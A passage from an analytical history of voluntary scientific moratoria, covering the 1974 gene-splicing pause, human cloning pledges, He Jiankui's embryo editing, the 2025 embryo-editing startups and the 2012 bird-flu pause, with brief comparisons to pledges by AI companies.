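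The moratorium had lasted seven months. For most of the experiments it covered, scientists then got permission to proceed with precautions.

### Was the moratorium "universally observed"?

Paul Berg and Maxine Singer, who helped to organise Asilomar, wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that, despite widespread consternation among scientists, "the moratorium was universally observed". Berg repeated the sentence almost word for word in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), and the National Library of Medicine's account uses the same phrase. Grace, who drew partly on the organisers' recollections, also concludes that scientists appear to have heeded the moratorium universally. The organisers knew the field well, but they also had reasons to remember the moratorium as a success, and the later accounts add little independent evidence.

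Nobody inspected laboratories or kept a register of experiments in 1974. The organisers could read the journals, listen to gossip and notice who was asking for materials such as EcoRI, for which Boyer's laboratory was a major source. Publication was probably the best check, because an academic would gain little from a forbidden experiment without publishing it, and publishing it would reveal the breach. That gives some reason to believe the organisers about scientists who wanted academic credit, but not about anyone content to work in secret, or to do an experiment early and publish it once the rules had changed.

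There seems to be no reliable count of the laboratories that could have done the work. It did not take great skill, since Watson thought the new procedure "needed only a child's mind to master". If 150 people, roughly the attendance at Asilomar, could have broken the moratorium, and each independently had a 1% chance of doing so during the seven months, there would still be a 22% chance that nobody did. A perfect record in a group of this size therefore doesn't show that a pledge would hold among 1,000 people, where the same 1% chance would make at least one breach almost certain.

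The short duration mattered too. If each of the 150 people had kept the same monthly risk of breaking the pledge for five years, the chance of a perfect record would have been almost zero. The biologists did not really decide independently of one another, but the success of a seven-month pause is still weak evidence that one with no set end would hold.

The scientists gave up some time and, in a few cases, a project they cared about. Their rivals had stopped too, so waiting didn't usually put them behind. Watson, who soon called himself a "jackass" for signing, had suggested the conference partly to keep the delay short. The forbidden experiments also had little commercial value, since nobody was proposing to sell bacteria with tumour-virus genes or new antibiotic resistance. W, the decision rule's term for the gain from breaking the pledge, consisted almost entirely of scientific credit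 and curiosity.

### The Soviet exception

The Soviet Union was starting a large secret biological weapons programme during these months. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. The programme did not come up at the conference because Baltimore had announced at the opening session that military uses would not be discussed.

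People who worked in the programme later described efforts to make plague and other diseases resistant to antibiotics, which is close to what the Berg letter's signers had wanted to prevent. There seems to be no public evidence that a Soviet laboratory did any of the named experiments between July 1974 and February 1975, when the programme was new and Soviet gene splicing lagged behind American work. "Universally observed" may therefore be literally true of those seven months. But the moratorium should not be credited with restraining the Soviet programme, whose leaders intended to use the technique for weapons whatever Western biologists decided.

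This exception gives little support to the argument about money. The Soviet scientists worked for a state that wanted weapons, and nobody was going to sell the results. The Soviet government had also signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and was prepared to break it, though that promise was much more solemn than a request from eleven biologists. The case does show that publication is a poor check on people who don't need to publish. Companies can also profit from research they keep secret.

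### A patent application during the moratorium

The first serious attempt to make money from gene splicing began before the moratorium and continued through it. On 20 May 1974 *The New York Times* reported Morrow's work on frog DNA and suggested that bacteria might one day make insulin for diabetics. Niels Reimers, who managed invention licensing at Stanford, read the article and approached Cohen. Cohen hesitated, but Reimers persuaded him that universities should not leave all the profits from their research to private companies. Cohen submitted a formal description of the invention on 24 June, a month before the Berg letter appeared with his signature and Boyer's.

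Stanford applied for the patent in November 1974. This was not a breach, because both men had promised only to defer certain experiments. But Reimers saw that it might look bad. In a February 1975 memo quoted by Yi, he described colleagues' unease that Stanford was seeking a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". Stanford's lawyer offered the reassurance that neither inventor would benefit personally. Participants in a meeting in Berg's office discussed whether to hand the invention to an outside body, abandon the patent or carry on, and Stanford carried on.

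Berg had never liked patenting academic work. According to Cobb, he was horrified to learn of the application a few weeks before Asilomar. If the news had spread, Cobb argues, the biologists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich quickly. Morrow and Robert Helling, a co-author on the first cloning paper, already knew, because Stanford's lawyer had asked them to sign away any claim to be inventors. Both refused. Helling recalled asking Cohen about the patent at Asilomar and getting no answer.

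Cohen later argued that the patent would make the research safer, because Stanford meant to require licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. The argument had some merit, since a university can enforce a licence as a contract, even against a company that has made no other promise to follow the guidelines. But Reimers himself had told the NIH that "the primary safeguard against misuse lies not in patent rights" but in scientists' own restraint.

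The patent office accepted most of the claims to the process in March 1975 and issued the first patent in December 1980. Stanford and the University of California are usually estimated to have earned about $255 million from the Cohen-Boyer patents. Stanford could wait for that money during the moratorium because the application protected its claim and filing one didn't require a forbidden experiment.

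### Genentech and the limits of the federal rules

In April 1976 Boyer and a young venture capitalist, Robert Swanson, founded Genentech to turn gene splicing into a business. The investment firm Kleiner-Perkins put in $100,000, which paid for insulin research in Boyer's university laboratory. When Genentech first sold shares to the public in October 1980, the price doubled almost immediately. Boyer had paid about $500 for his stake, and by the end of the first day of trading it was worth roughly $65 million. Berg learned that same day that he had won a Nobel Prize.

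Genentech did not have to follow the NIH guidelines as universities did. The NIH had no general power to police research, so it could enforce its guidelines only by making them a condition of its grants. A university scientist who broke them might lose a grant, but that penalty could not reach a company that paid for its own research. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes how the NIH's director persuaded President Ford to set up a committee to agree on common rules for all federal departments that sponsored such work.

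Congress could have closed the gap by passing a law. Representative Richard Ottinger proposed fines of up to $50,000 and prison for violations, and Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission made up mostly of non-scientists to license laboratories. Members had introduced sixteen bills by 1978, but none became law. Berg and other scientists lobbied against them, and Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill.

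Companies largely followed the guidelines anyway, according to Grace. This is hard to confirm because company laboratories had no inspectors, but companies had several reasons besides conscience to comply. An accident or a scandal might have led to legislation like the bills in Congress, and Stanford was planning to put the guidelines into its licences. The National Library of Medicine adds that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their own regulatory powers, and a company hoping to sell a drug had reason not to antagonise the agency that would have to approve it.

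### The race to clone insulin

At the time, diabetics injected insulin from pigs and cattle, and anyone who could make human insulin in bacteria would have a large market. Three American groups led the race to clone the gene: Walter Gilbert's at Harvard, the collaborating laboratories of Howard Goodman and William Rutter at UCSF, and Boyer's, working for Genentech. The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for cloning the natural human gene, and there were hardly any.

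Boyer avoided the problem by making the gene from chemicals. The guidelines were strict about natural human DNA because fragments of it might carry unknown genes or viruses, but a chemist who builds a gene from scratch knows its whole sequence. In February 1977 he arranged a contract with Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, who specialised in synthetic DNA at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles. Riggs later said that the safety controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". The group made a smaller human hormone in bacteria by December 1977 and human insulin by September 1978. The drug company Eli Lilly then signed a contract with Genentech and began selling the insulin in 1982.

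Gilbert also stayed within the rules, though this hindered his work. In 1976 the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month halt on the riskier experiments while residents reviewed them. His group eventually took its work to a P4 laboratory in Britain, where it managed to clone only rat genes.

Human insulin was worth a great deal, but W in the decision rule was small for Genentech because the company could make the same product by a permitted route. Boyer had a strong reason to find that route, and his company won partly because he did. AI companies would have a similar alternative if a pledge banned one method of building a powerful model, but not if it banned the model itself.

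### The uncertified plasmid at UCSF

The best-documented breach of the new rules happened in Goodman's laboratory in early 1977. Scientists could use a plasmid for this kind of work only after the NIH's director had certified it. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher trying to clone the rat insulin gene, obtained a plasmid called pBR322 from Boyer's laboratory. An NIH committee had recommended pBR322, but the director had not yet certified it. Yi dates Ullrich's experiments with it from 16 January to 3 March.

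Ullrich began by mistake, because he thought that approval was enough. But the UCSF scientists learned on 4 February that pBR322 was not certified, and they continued for another month, in which they showed that one of the clones contained the insulin gene. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, about six weeks after they learned of the error and after Rutter had informally consulted a senior NIH official. These dates contradict the scientists' claim, reported in The Harvard Crimson (1977), that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised the error.

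The NIH certified a different plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April, and Ullrich repeated the experiment with it. Rutter and Goodman announced the result at a press conference on 23 May without mentioning the earlier clones. Other scientists were surprised that the group had finished so quickly when a Harvard team was taking considerably longer over similar work. Some suspected that the published experiment, apparently completed within three weeks of the certification, had not been done as described. A less damaging explanation is that the group already knew what worked from making the bacteria it later destroyed.

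UCSF investigated after rumours spread, and *Science* published the story in the autumn of 1977. Senators questioned the scientists at a hearing, and the university sent the NIH a report in January 1978. No fine, lost grant or dismissal seems to have followed, and the penalty for the people in the laboratory was mostly embarrassment and a few weeks spent repeating the experiment. Years later, in a patent suit against Eli Lilly, a trial judge held the university's insulin patent unenforceable, partly because of how it had handled the plasmid question. An appeals court reversed that finding in 1997 but ruled against the university on other grounds.

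The breach also put hardly anyone in danger. The NIH certified pBR322 a few months later (*Early Cloning and Recombinant DNA Technology at Herbert W. Boyer's UCSF Laboratory* (Betlach, 2002) lists the memo, dated 6 July 1977), and the plasmid became one of the most widely used in biology. The scientists had good reason to think they were breaking a paperwork rule. So the episode shows people ignoring a safety procedure under competitive pressure, but not knowingly taking a serious risk for profit.

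It is also uncertain how far money caused it, because commercial prospects and scientific credit both encouraged it. Ullrich was a university researcher in a race for a discovery that would have made his name even if nobody could have sold it. But a microbiologist at UCSF complained of "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab" and souring relations between colleagues. A writer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory around this time found the young scientists intensely competitive, and thought that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

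### Conscience or fear of outside regulation

Biologists may have kept the moratorium because they believed the danger was real and felt responsible for it. Mertz's decision supports this explanation, as does Berg's: he suspended his own research in the winter of 1971, when no politician was taking an interest. At an earlier meeting at Asilomar, in January 1973, he compared doing less to playing "Russian roulette" with the welfare of people who depended on scientists' judgement. He then had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40, and the tests showed that all of them had been exposed to the virus. So some of the caution was also ordinary concern for their own health, which scientists would have without a pledge or a regulator.

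The other explanation is that the scientists wanted to keep control of their field. On the last evening of the 1975 conference, lawyers told them that they might be personally liable for an accident, and Berg recalled that this "put the fear of God into the audience". Alex Capron, one of the lawyers, told Michigan Public (2025) that they had also warned that if the scientists did not take the lead, "there would be others who would step in", with less knowledge and less sympathy for research. Cobb writes that the participants accepted rules because they feared that federal regulation would be harsher. Berg wrote that they had a stake in not leaving the rules to others, and in 1995 he and Singer listed avoiding restrictive legislation among the benefits of their prudence.

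The two motives probably mattered at different times. Fear of regulation explains the vote at Asilomar well, because the lawyers had raised it the night before and several of the scientists who cited it were explaining that vote. It explains Mertz's choice in 1971 poorly. The July 1974 moratorium falls in between, because few people outside biology had heard of gene splicing, but some scientists and science journalists already thought the public might restrict research if it came to doubt that scientists were responsible.

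Some biologists thought the danger was imaginary, but as far as anyone knows they waited too, so fear of causing an epidemic can't explain their restraint. They may have felt bound by what their colleagues had agreed, worried about their reputations and grants, or expected legislation if anyone broke the moratorium. The field was small enough for a breach to be embarrassing, and seven months was not long to put up with a precaution they considered silly.

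If biologists kept the 1974 moratorium largely out of self-interest, a pledge on AI would need a similar threat behind it. The biologists could reasonably expect legislators to step in unless they kept a good record. An AI company that expects no regulation whatever it does has less to gain from keeping its word.

### What changed when the money arrived

Gene splicing comes close to a before-and-after test of whether money weakens restraint. Boyer signed the Berg letter in 1974 and founded Genentech in 1976, and the uncertified plasmid came from his laboratory in 1977. No one is known to have broken the moratorium, but there was at least one clear breach of the rules that replaced it, by a group trying to win a race with commercial value. This is some support for the view that money weakens restraint.

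The comparison is weak, though. The scientists at UCSF broke a safety rule about certification, almost two years after the moratorium had ended. A request to leave a few experiments alone for some months is easy to understand and follow. The guidelines ran to many pages, applied indefinitely and changed as the NIH certified new materials, so even people with no financial interest would have broken them now and then. By 1977 there were also more scientists in the field and journalists were watching them more closely, so a breach was more likely to happen and to become known.

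Fear had also faded. In February 1978 Berg drafted a letter citing more than 250 studies with "no indication of harm to humans or the environment", and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines that year. So in the decision rule, the moral cost of a breach, m, had fallen while W was rising. A biologist who ignored a rule in 1977 may have cared more about winning than in 1974, or may have stopped believing in the danger.

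The other competitors' behaviour counts against the strong claim that scientists will break the rules whenever it pays. Boyer redesigned his project to avoid the strictest rules, and Gilbert took his across the Atlantic to comply with them. None of the three groups is known to have cloned the human gene secretly in an ordinary laboratory, although the prize was large and UCSF's experience suggested that the penalty would be small. Patents may partly explain their restraint, because a company defending a patent has to explain in court how it did the work.

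The scientists bound by the moratorium never faced this kind of temptation. In July 1974 Genentech did not exist and the first genetically engineered drug was eight years away. The few people who saw the commercial prospects could pursue them by filing a patent application. In 2004 Berg wrote that newer disputes in biology were "often beset with economic self-interest" and that a conference like Asilomar would fail to settle them. He wrote this four years before his remark that it is too late once company scientists dominate a field.

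## Human cloning and embryo editing, 1997 to 2026

In February 1997 a Scottish team announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The scientists had moved the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from an udder cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. They then implanted the embryo in another sheep. Dolly was a genetic copy of the ewe that supplied the udder cell, and the same method might in principle produce a copy of a person.

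President Bill Clinton asked a bioethics commission to report within 90 days, barred federal money for human cloning, and asked privately funded scientists to pause such work voluntarily. The biotechnology industry's trade body, BIO, backed his request in a letter to him, *Support of Voluntary Moratorium*. Scientific societies soon extended the pause from a few months to several years.

### The pledges that followed Dolly

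In September 1997 the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology adopted a voluntary five-year moratorium on cloning human beings, after a committee representing its 14 member societies voted unanimously for it. The Society for Developmental Biology also adopted a five-year moratorium, which it could extend. The American Medical Association called for another in February 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AMA Seeks 5-Year Cloning Moratorium*. In a catalogue note, the National Library of Medicine gives the number of scientists who signed as more than 67,000. That is far more than could have been working on cloning, so it probably counts the members of societies that adopted the moratorium, most of whom would have made no personal promise.

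FASEB's definition covered only the transfer of a body cell's nucleus into an egg followed by pregnancy and birth, so scientists could still clone human embryos for research. FASEB's president, Ralph Yount, said that biologists had no intention of cloning anyone, and he warned that a law against it must not hinder research on repairing damaged tissue. The medical association also urged Congress not to pass a ban that would interfere with research. Like the biologists at Asilomar, the societies were partly trying to keep legislators away from work they cared about, and this time their members gave up almost nothing by making the promise.

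### Claims of cloned babies

Most of the people who said they would clone a human were outsiders whom the scientific societies could not influence. Richard Seed, an American physicist, announced in January 1998 that he would open a cloning clinic. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelian religious movement, announced in December 2002 that a cloned girl had been born, but never let independent scientists test her DNA. Two fertility specialists, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, also made claims about cloned embryos or pregnancies, but produced no child. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, called for an international moratorium in 2001. The Scientist's *Royal Society calls for moratorium on human reproductive cloning* reported that the head of the society's working group complained of "unchallenged publicity" for such groups.

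Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. A simple DNA comparison between the child and the supposed original would largely settle a claim. The people who announced these births wanted attention, so their failure to provide such a comparison is good evidence that they had no clone. A birth that everyone involved kept secret is harder to rule out.

### Why nobody seems to have cloned a person

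The medical danger alone would have deterred most doctors. The Scottish team had used 277 reconstructed eggs to produce one lamb. FASEB, explaining its moratorium, noted that most animal clones died before or at birth and that many survivors had abnormalities. A doctor who tried to clone a person would have needed many eggs and many women willing to risk miscarriage, and might well have produced a severely ill child and been sued.

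For a long time the first steps didn't work in humans either. A South Korean team claimed in 2004 to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, but the result was fraudulent, and nobody succeeded until 2013. So throughout the original five years, scientists were promising not to do something none of them could do.

Many countries also passed laws against cloning people. Britain, for example, made it a crime in 2001 to place a cloned embryo in a woman. In January 2002, the US National Academies recommended an enforceable ban with substantial penalties (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Congress never passed one, because members could not agree on whether to ban cloning embryos for research too. But several states passed bans, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to stop anyone who tried to clone a person without its permission.

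A similar dispute weakened the United Nations' non-binding 2005 declaration on human cloning. *Germline genome editing* (Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, 2021) points out that many of the countries that refused to support the declaration already had scientists doing advanced research that it would have affected. Scientists and governments readily gave up the idea of cloning babies, but they fought to keep the option of cloning embryos, which were useful.

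Animal cloning was legal, and plenty of scientists were willing to do it for money. A California company sold a cloned cat for $50,000 in 2004, a South Korean team cloned a dog in 2005, and Korean and American companies later sold cloned pets for about $50,000 to $100,000 each. Polo players and breeders bought cloned horses. These companies accepted a high rate of failed pregnancies, since customers paid for a healthy animal and seldom asked about the others. But the market was small even without a ban, and the company that sold the cat closed in 2006 for lack of customers.

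Some bereaved parents or infertile couples would probably have paid at least as much for a cloned child. But most infertile couples could more safely use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) or donated eggs or sperm, and public disgust would have made it hard for a clinic to advertise cloning. Breaking the pledge therefore offered only a modest gain, and the likely penalties included prison in some countries and the end of a medical career almost anywhere.

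The pledge probably accounts for little of the restraint. Its five-year terms ended around 2002, and even if some societies renewed them, a renewed pledge was a minor obstacle compared with a criminal law. The comparison with animals can't show how much law, danger and disgust each contributed, because all three applied to cloning people and barely applied to cloning cats. But it does suggest that something other than scientists' reluctance to clone for profit prevented human cloning.

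### The 2015 statement on embryo editing

Embryo editing is easier than cloning, and the case for it is stronger. CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, uses a short piece of RNA to guide a cutting enzyme to a chosen place in a cell's DNA. Doctors can edit a patient's blood cells to treat sickle-cell disease, and the patient's children don't inherit the change. Heritable editing, also called germline editing, changes an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting child can pass the change on to later generations.

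In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington. Its twelve organisers included two signers of the 1974 letter on gene splicing, Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who was the chair. Their statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), concluded that any clinical use of heritable editing would be irresponsible "unless and until" two conditions were met:

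- the relevant questions of safety and efficacy had been resolved, after weighing the risks, potential benefits and alternatives;
- there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

Even then, the statement said, clinical use (including clinical research) should go ahead only under proper regulatory oversight. But it called for intensive laboratory research, including on human embryos, so long as nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. It also asked for the limits on clinical use to be revisited regularly.

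The twelve organisers spoke only for themselves, and the thousands of scientists who took part in the summit promised nothing. The statement was therefore less like a pledge than a norm, a standard that scientists expected one another to follow. Some official bodies soon described the norm more permissively. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* (2018) reports the German Ethics Council's observation that opinion had moved from forbidding heritable editing while its risks were unknown to permitting it if they were known.

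### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had aimed to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. According to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), his team forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. Two women became pregnant and gave birth to three babies. Clinics could already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the children to the risk of unintended mutations for little benefit.

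On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for illegal medical practice. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. BioNews' *Chinese scientist who created genome-edited babies jailed* reports that all three face a lifelong ban on work in assisted reproduction. The court held that they had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain".

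The fame He Jiankui stood to gain from editing embryos is easier to document than any financial gain. He had founded a company, Direct Genomics, but it sold DNA sequencing and did not depend on edited babies. He had also reportedly discussed offering embryo editing to medical tourists on the Chinese island of Hainan, so he may have hoped to run a profitable clinic later. But no customers were waiting to pay him large sums, and no company had hired him to do the experiment. His case is therefore better evidence that the prospect of being first can lead a scientist to break a norm than that money can.

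He Jiankui also did not work in complete secrecy. *The Untold Story of the ‘Circle of Trust’* (Cohen, 2019), published in *Science*, reports that a public relations specialist he had hired listed about five dozen people outside the study who knew or suspected what he was doing before the news broke. It also describes his growing reputation as a "scientist-entrepreneur". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) names three Stanford scientists who had extensive contact with him and knew or strongly suspected his intentions. Stanford later cleared them of taking part. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy in April 2018 and objected, but he remained an adviser to Direct Genomics until the story became public, according to the Associated Press's *Chinese scientist He Jiankui told US Nobelist about gene-edited babies*.

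If each of the sixty people who knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing had independently had a 5% chance of raising the alarm in public, the chance that all of them stayed quiet would have been less than 5%. The real chance per person was therefore probably lower, at least for a secret of this kind. Some only suspected, some had promised confidentiality, and some tried to dissuade him in private. Scientists abroad also had no obvious authority to tell, since they had no standing with Chinese regulators. Colleagues who disapprove of a large project may therefore not expose it, though a journalist did force this one into the open by finding the trial's registration documents.

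### What happened to the norm after the breach

The norm survived its first breach, and eight years after the twins' birth, the only confirmed births from edited embryos are theirs and that of a third child. The breach exposed the three children to a serious risk, but the damage did not spread beyond them, so other scientists still had something to gain by holding back.

The organisers of the second summit, in Hong Kong, heard the claim in person, and their first response was mixed. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) called the procedure irresponsible and contrary to international norms, but also said it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. The scientists who condemned the breach were also preparing for the forbidden work to become acceptable, which is consistent with the 2015 statement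 but could easily look like a retreat.

In March 2019 Eric Lander of the Broad Institute, Berg, two leading developers of CRISPR and others from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical use of heritable genome editing. According to BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*, countries would voluntarily commit not to approve such editing unless certain conditions were met, and laboratory research could continue. The pledge would therefore come from governments rather than individual scientists. The NIH wanted the moratorium to take effect immediately, Axios reported in *NIH and experts call for global moratorium on editing human embryos* (2019).

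Sarah Norcross, whose charity publishes BioNews, objected that a moratorium would not have deterred He Jiankui, who had already ignored a clear consensus and worked in secret. Kaan and colleagues later added that researchers might move to countries with looser rules. They preferred to rely on gatekeepers such as journals, funders, fertility clinics and biotechnology companies, which can refuse to publish, fund or supply the work.

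The norm was tested again in June 2019. Discover's *NIH Director on Human Gene Editing* reports that the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans that month to implant edited embryos, first to disable the same gene as He Jiankui and then to correct a form of inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry called clinical use premature, and Rebrikov is not known to have started a pregnancy. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

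*Evolved Eugenics and Reinforcement of "Othering"*, a 2023 paper, criticizes the international consensus for being non-binding and relying on scientists' good faith. That is true of the summit statements, but many countries now also have laws restricting embryo editing. Fortune (2025) reports that it is illegal or blocked by funding restrictions in 70 countries. In the United States, Congress has since 2015 barred the FDA from considering applications for trials that involve edited embryos, which makes a lawful trial impossible. The 2018 breach led to stronger penalties, so scientists' restraint since then is weaker evidence that they keep voluntary promises than their restraint before it.

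### Investors arrive in 2025

Three American companies that hope to edit embryos became known in 2025. The best funded, Preventive, is in San Francisco. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, trained under Jennifer Doudna, who helped to invent CRISPR editing and to organise the 2015 summit. He announced almost $30 million in private funding, according to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. The investors include Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; his husband, Oliver Mulherin; and Brian Armstrong, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

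Preventive says it will not attempt a birth until research shows that editing is safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive's executives had privately spoken of a couple interested in taking part. One of the Journal's reporters told KQED that Harrington disputes this. Business Standard (2025), citing the Journal, reported that the company has been looking at other jurisdictions because of the American ban.

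The other two companies have closed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), relays a Financial Times report that Bootstrap Bio shut down in late 2025 because it could not raise more money. Its founder, Chase Denecke, said few venture capitalists understood the technology or how to sell it. Manhattan Genomics dissolved after its two founders quarrelled over where to run the business, and returned its capital to investors. Neither company had announced a scientific breakthrough.

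One of Manhattan's founders, Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. Its scientists extract stem cells from donated embryos and test whether gene editors can correct mutations in the cells (NPR, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026). Tie hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban. One couple invested in Origin and gave it three embryos carrying a mutation that causes bowel cancer in the wife's family. The benefit to them would be a healthy child, and a moral appeal to scientific restraint may do little to outweigh that.

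A fourth company, Nucleus Genomics, already sells embryo screening for $9,999 through more than 165 clinics. 凤凰网 reports that Nucleus is paying for embryo-editing research at Columbia University and hopes to eventually offer editing to its customers. Because Nucleus already has revenue and access to parents, it could profit from a change in the law sooner than a company that has only a laboratory.

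Tie rules out editing for intelligence or other enhancements, but some supporters of embryo editing do not. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a June 2025 meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley, where the organisers wanted to introduce investors to companies and some participants wanted smarter and stronger children. The gene-editing researcher Fyodor Urnov told NPR that he doubts the companies are honest about their aims. If he is right, the companies' potential market is much larger than the few couples who cannot avoid an inherited disease by screening embryos.

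### The ten-year moratorium

On 27 May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. Bruce Levine, a past president of ISCT, said that scientists lacked the tools to make it safe "now and for at least the next 10 years". Their announcement, the Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), proposes stronger laws and asks institutions to deny academic and financial rewards to researchers who proceed without approval. It would also restrict those researchers' access to equipment and materials. These measures are meant to reduce what researchers gain by proceeding, which earlier statements had mostly not addressed.

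Companies can have commercial reasons to support this moratorium as well as to oppose it. The alliance has more than 400 members, including companies that develop gene therapies for existing patients. Those companies would earn nothing from edited babies, and a scandal over a child harmed by editing could frighten their patients and regulators. Their safety concerns may still be sincere, but they gave up little by calling for the moratorium.

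The three groups repeated it in November 2025, after news of the startups. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), they attacked "profit-driven attempts to rewrite the human germline" and asked regulators, funders and journals to deny legitimacy to anyone working outside established frameworks. In August 2026, Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* made the case again, citing a lack of medical need as well as the risks.

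Meanwhile the technique was improving. In June 2026 Columbia researchers edited early human embryos with notable precision, according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*. They used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. But a trade magazine reported that month, in a headline listed by ISCT, that base editing in human embryos "fixes some mutations and creates others".

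### Inside the terms, but trying to change them

As of late October 2026, no company is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The 2015 statement called for laboratory work of the kind Origin describes to proceed, and Preventive's promise to establish safety first matches one of the statement's conditions. The public evidence suggests that companies have mostly worked within the norm, and that investors' money has not yet led any of them to break it.

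It is a weak test of temptation, however, because the thirty million dollars is funding for research, not a profit that anyone can collect by breaking the rules. A company that illegally produced a baby from an edited embryo could not sell the procedure in its home country, and an unhealthy child would probably destroy the business. Investors make money only if embryo editing becomes legal and parents trust it, so for now the companies have a financial reason to be careful, whatever their founders believe.

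Money also gives them a reason to change the rules, and may be eroding the norm without anyone breaking it. The 2015 statement required broad social consensus as well as safety, but Preventive's stated limit covers only safety. Tie says that regulators, bioethicists and patients must decide together how to use the technology, but she also argues that it would be unethical not to pursue it if it proves safe. Laboratory data can't establish social consensus, so companies that treat safety as the main obstacle are following a looser standard than the one the scientists set.

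A clinic abroad could loosen the standard further. Denecke expected the first customers to be parents who travelled to countries with permissive IVF rules. A clinic there might obey every local law and still violate the 2015 statement, which asked for consensus and proper oversight. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reports that regulatory uncertainty and ethical objections are still keeping some investors away. If a company convinces itself in 2030 that its method is safe, it will have something to sell with five years left in the ten-year moratorium.

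## Bird flu experiments and mirror life, 2011 to 2026

The scientists who paused their bird flu experiments in January 2012 were funded by government grants and had nothing to sell, unlike embryo-editing companies, which have investors to satisfy. These virologists worked on H5N1, a virus that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. It did not spread from person to person, so those people probably caught it directly from birds. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that he had altered H5N1 so that it passed between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison had similar results. Both men said the work would help the world prepare for a pandemic. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape from a laboratory or that terrorists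 might copy it.

### The 2012 pause on bird flu experiments

On 20 December 2011 the US government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the main conclusions of the two studies but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work, according to Nature's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). A month later 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a voluntary 60-day pause in a letter, *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012). During the pause they would not do research likely to make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, or experiment with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. They would continue to test how easily H5N1 viruses found in nature could spread, according to the text of the letter reprinted in Vice's *Much Ado About Bird Flu*.

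All 39 scientists made a promise about their own work. In 1974 only eleven biologists had made such a promise, and everyone else followed their request. Halts of either kind were rare. In *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, Grady (2012) named the 1974 gene-splicing moratorium as the only other suspension of biomedical research in the United States.

When the 60 days ran out, the researchers extended the pause to give governments time to review their safety rules. In March 2012 the American advisory board that had wanted the details withheld changed its mind, and both papers appeared in full by the end of June. Fouchier and Kawaoka therefore received credit for their discovery while the pause was still in force, and had to postpone only the follow-up experiments.

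By October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka wanted to resume. In *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (2012), they argued that the work was essential and that researchers with their governments' approval should go ahead. On 23 January 2013, the original signers and one other researcher declared the pause over. It had lasted a year, about six times as long as first announced.

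No signer is known to have broken the pledge, but nobody inspected laboratories, just as nobody had in 1974. Other people did want to do these experiments. Doherty and Thomas (2012), who had both signed the pause, mention in *Dangerous for ferrets* that other groups had apparently tried and failed to make a transmissible virus by a different method. A rival who succeeded would have had a famous result, but only the third of its kind.

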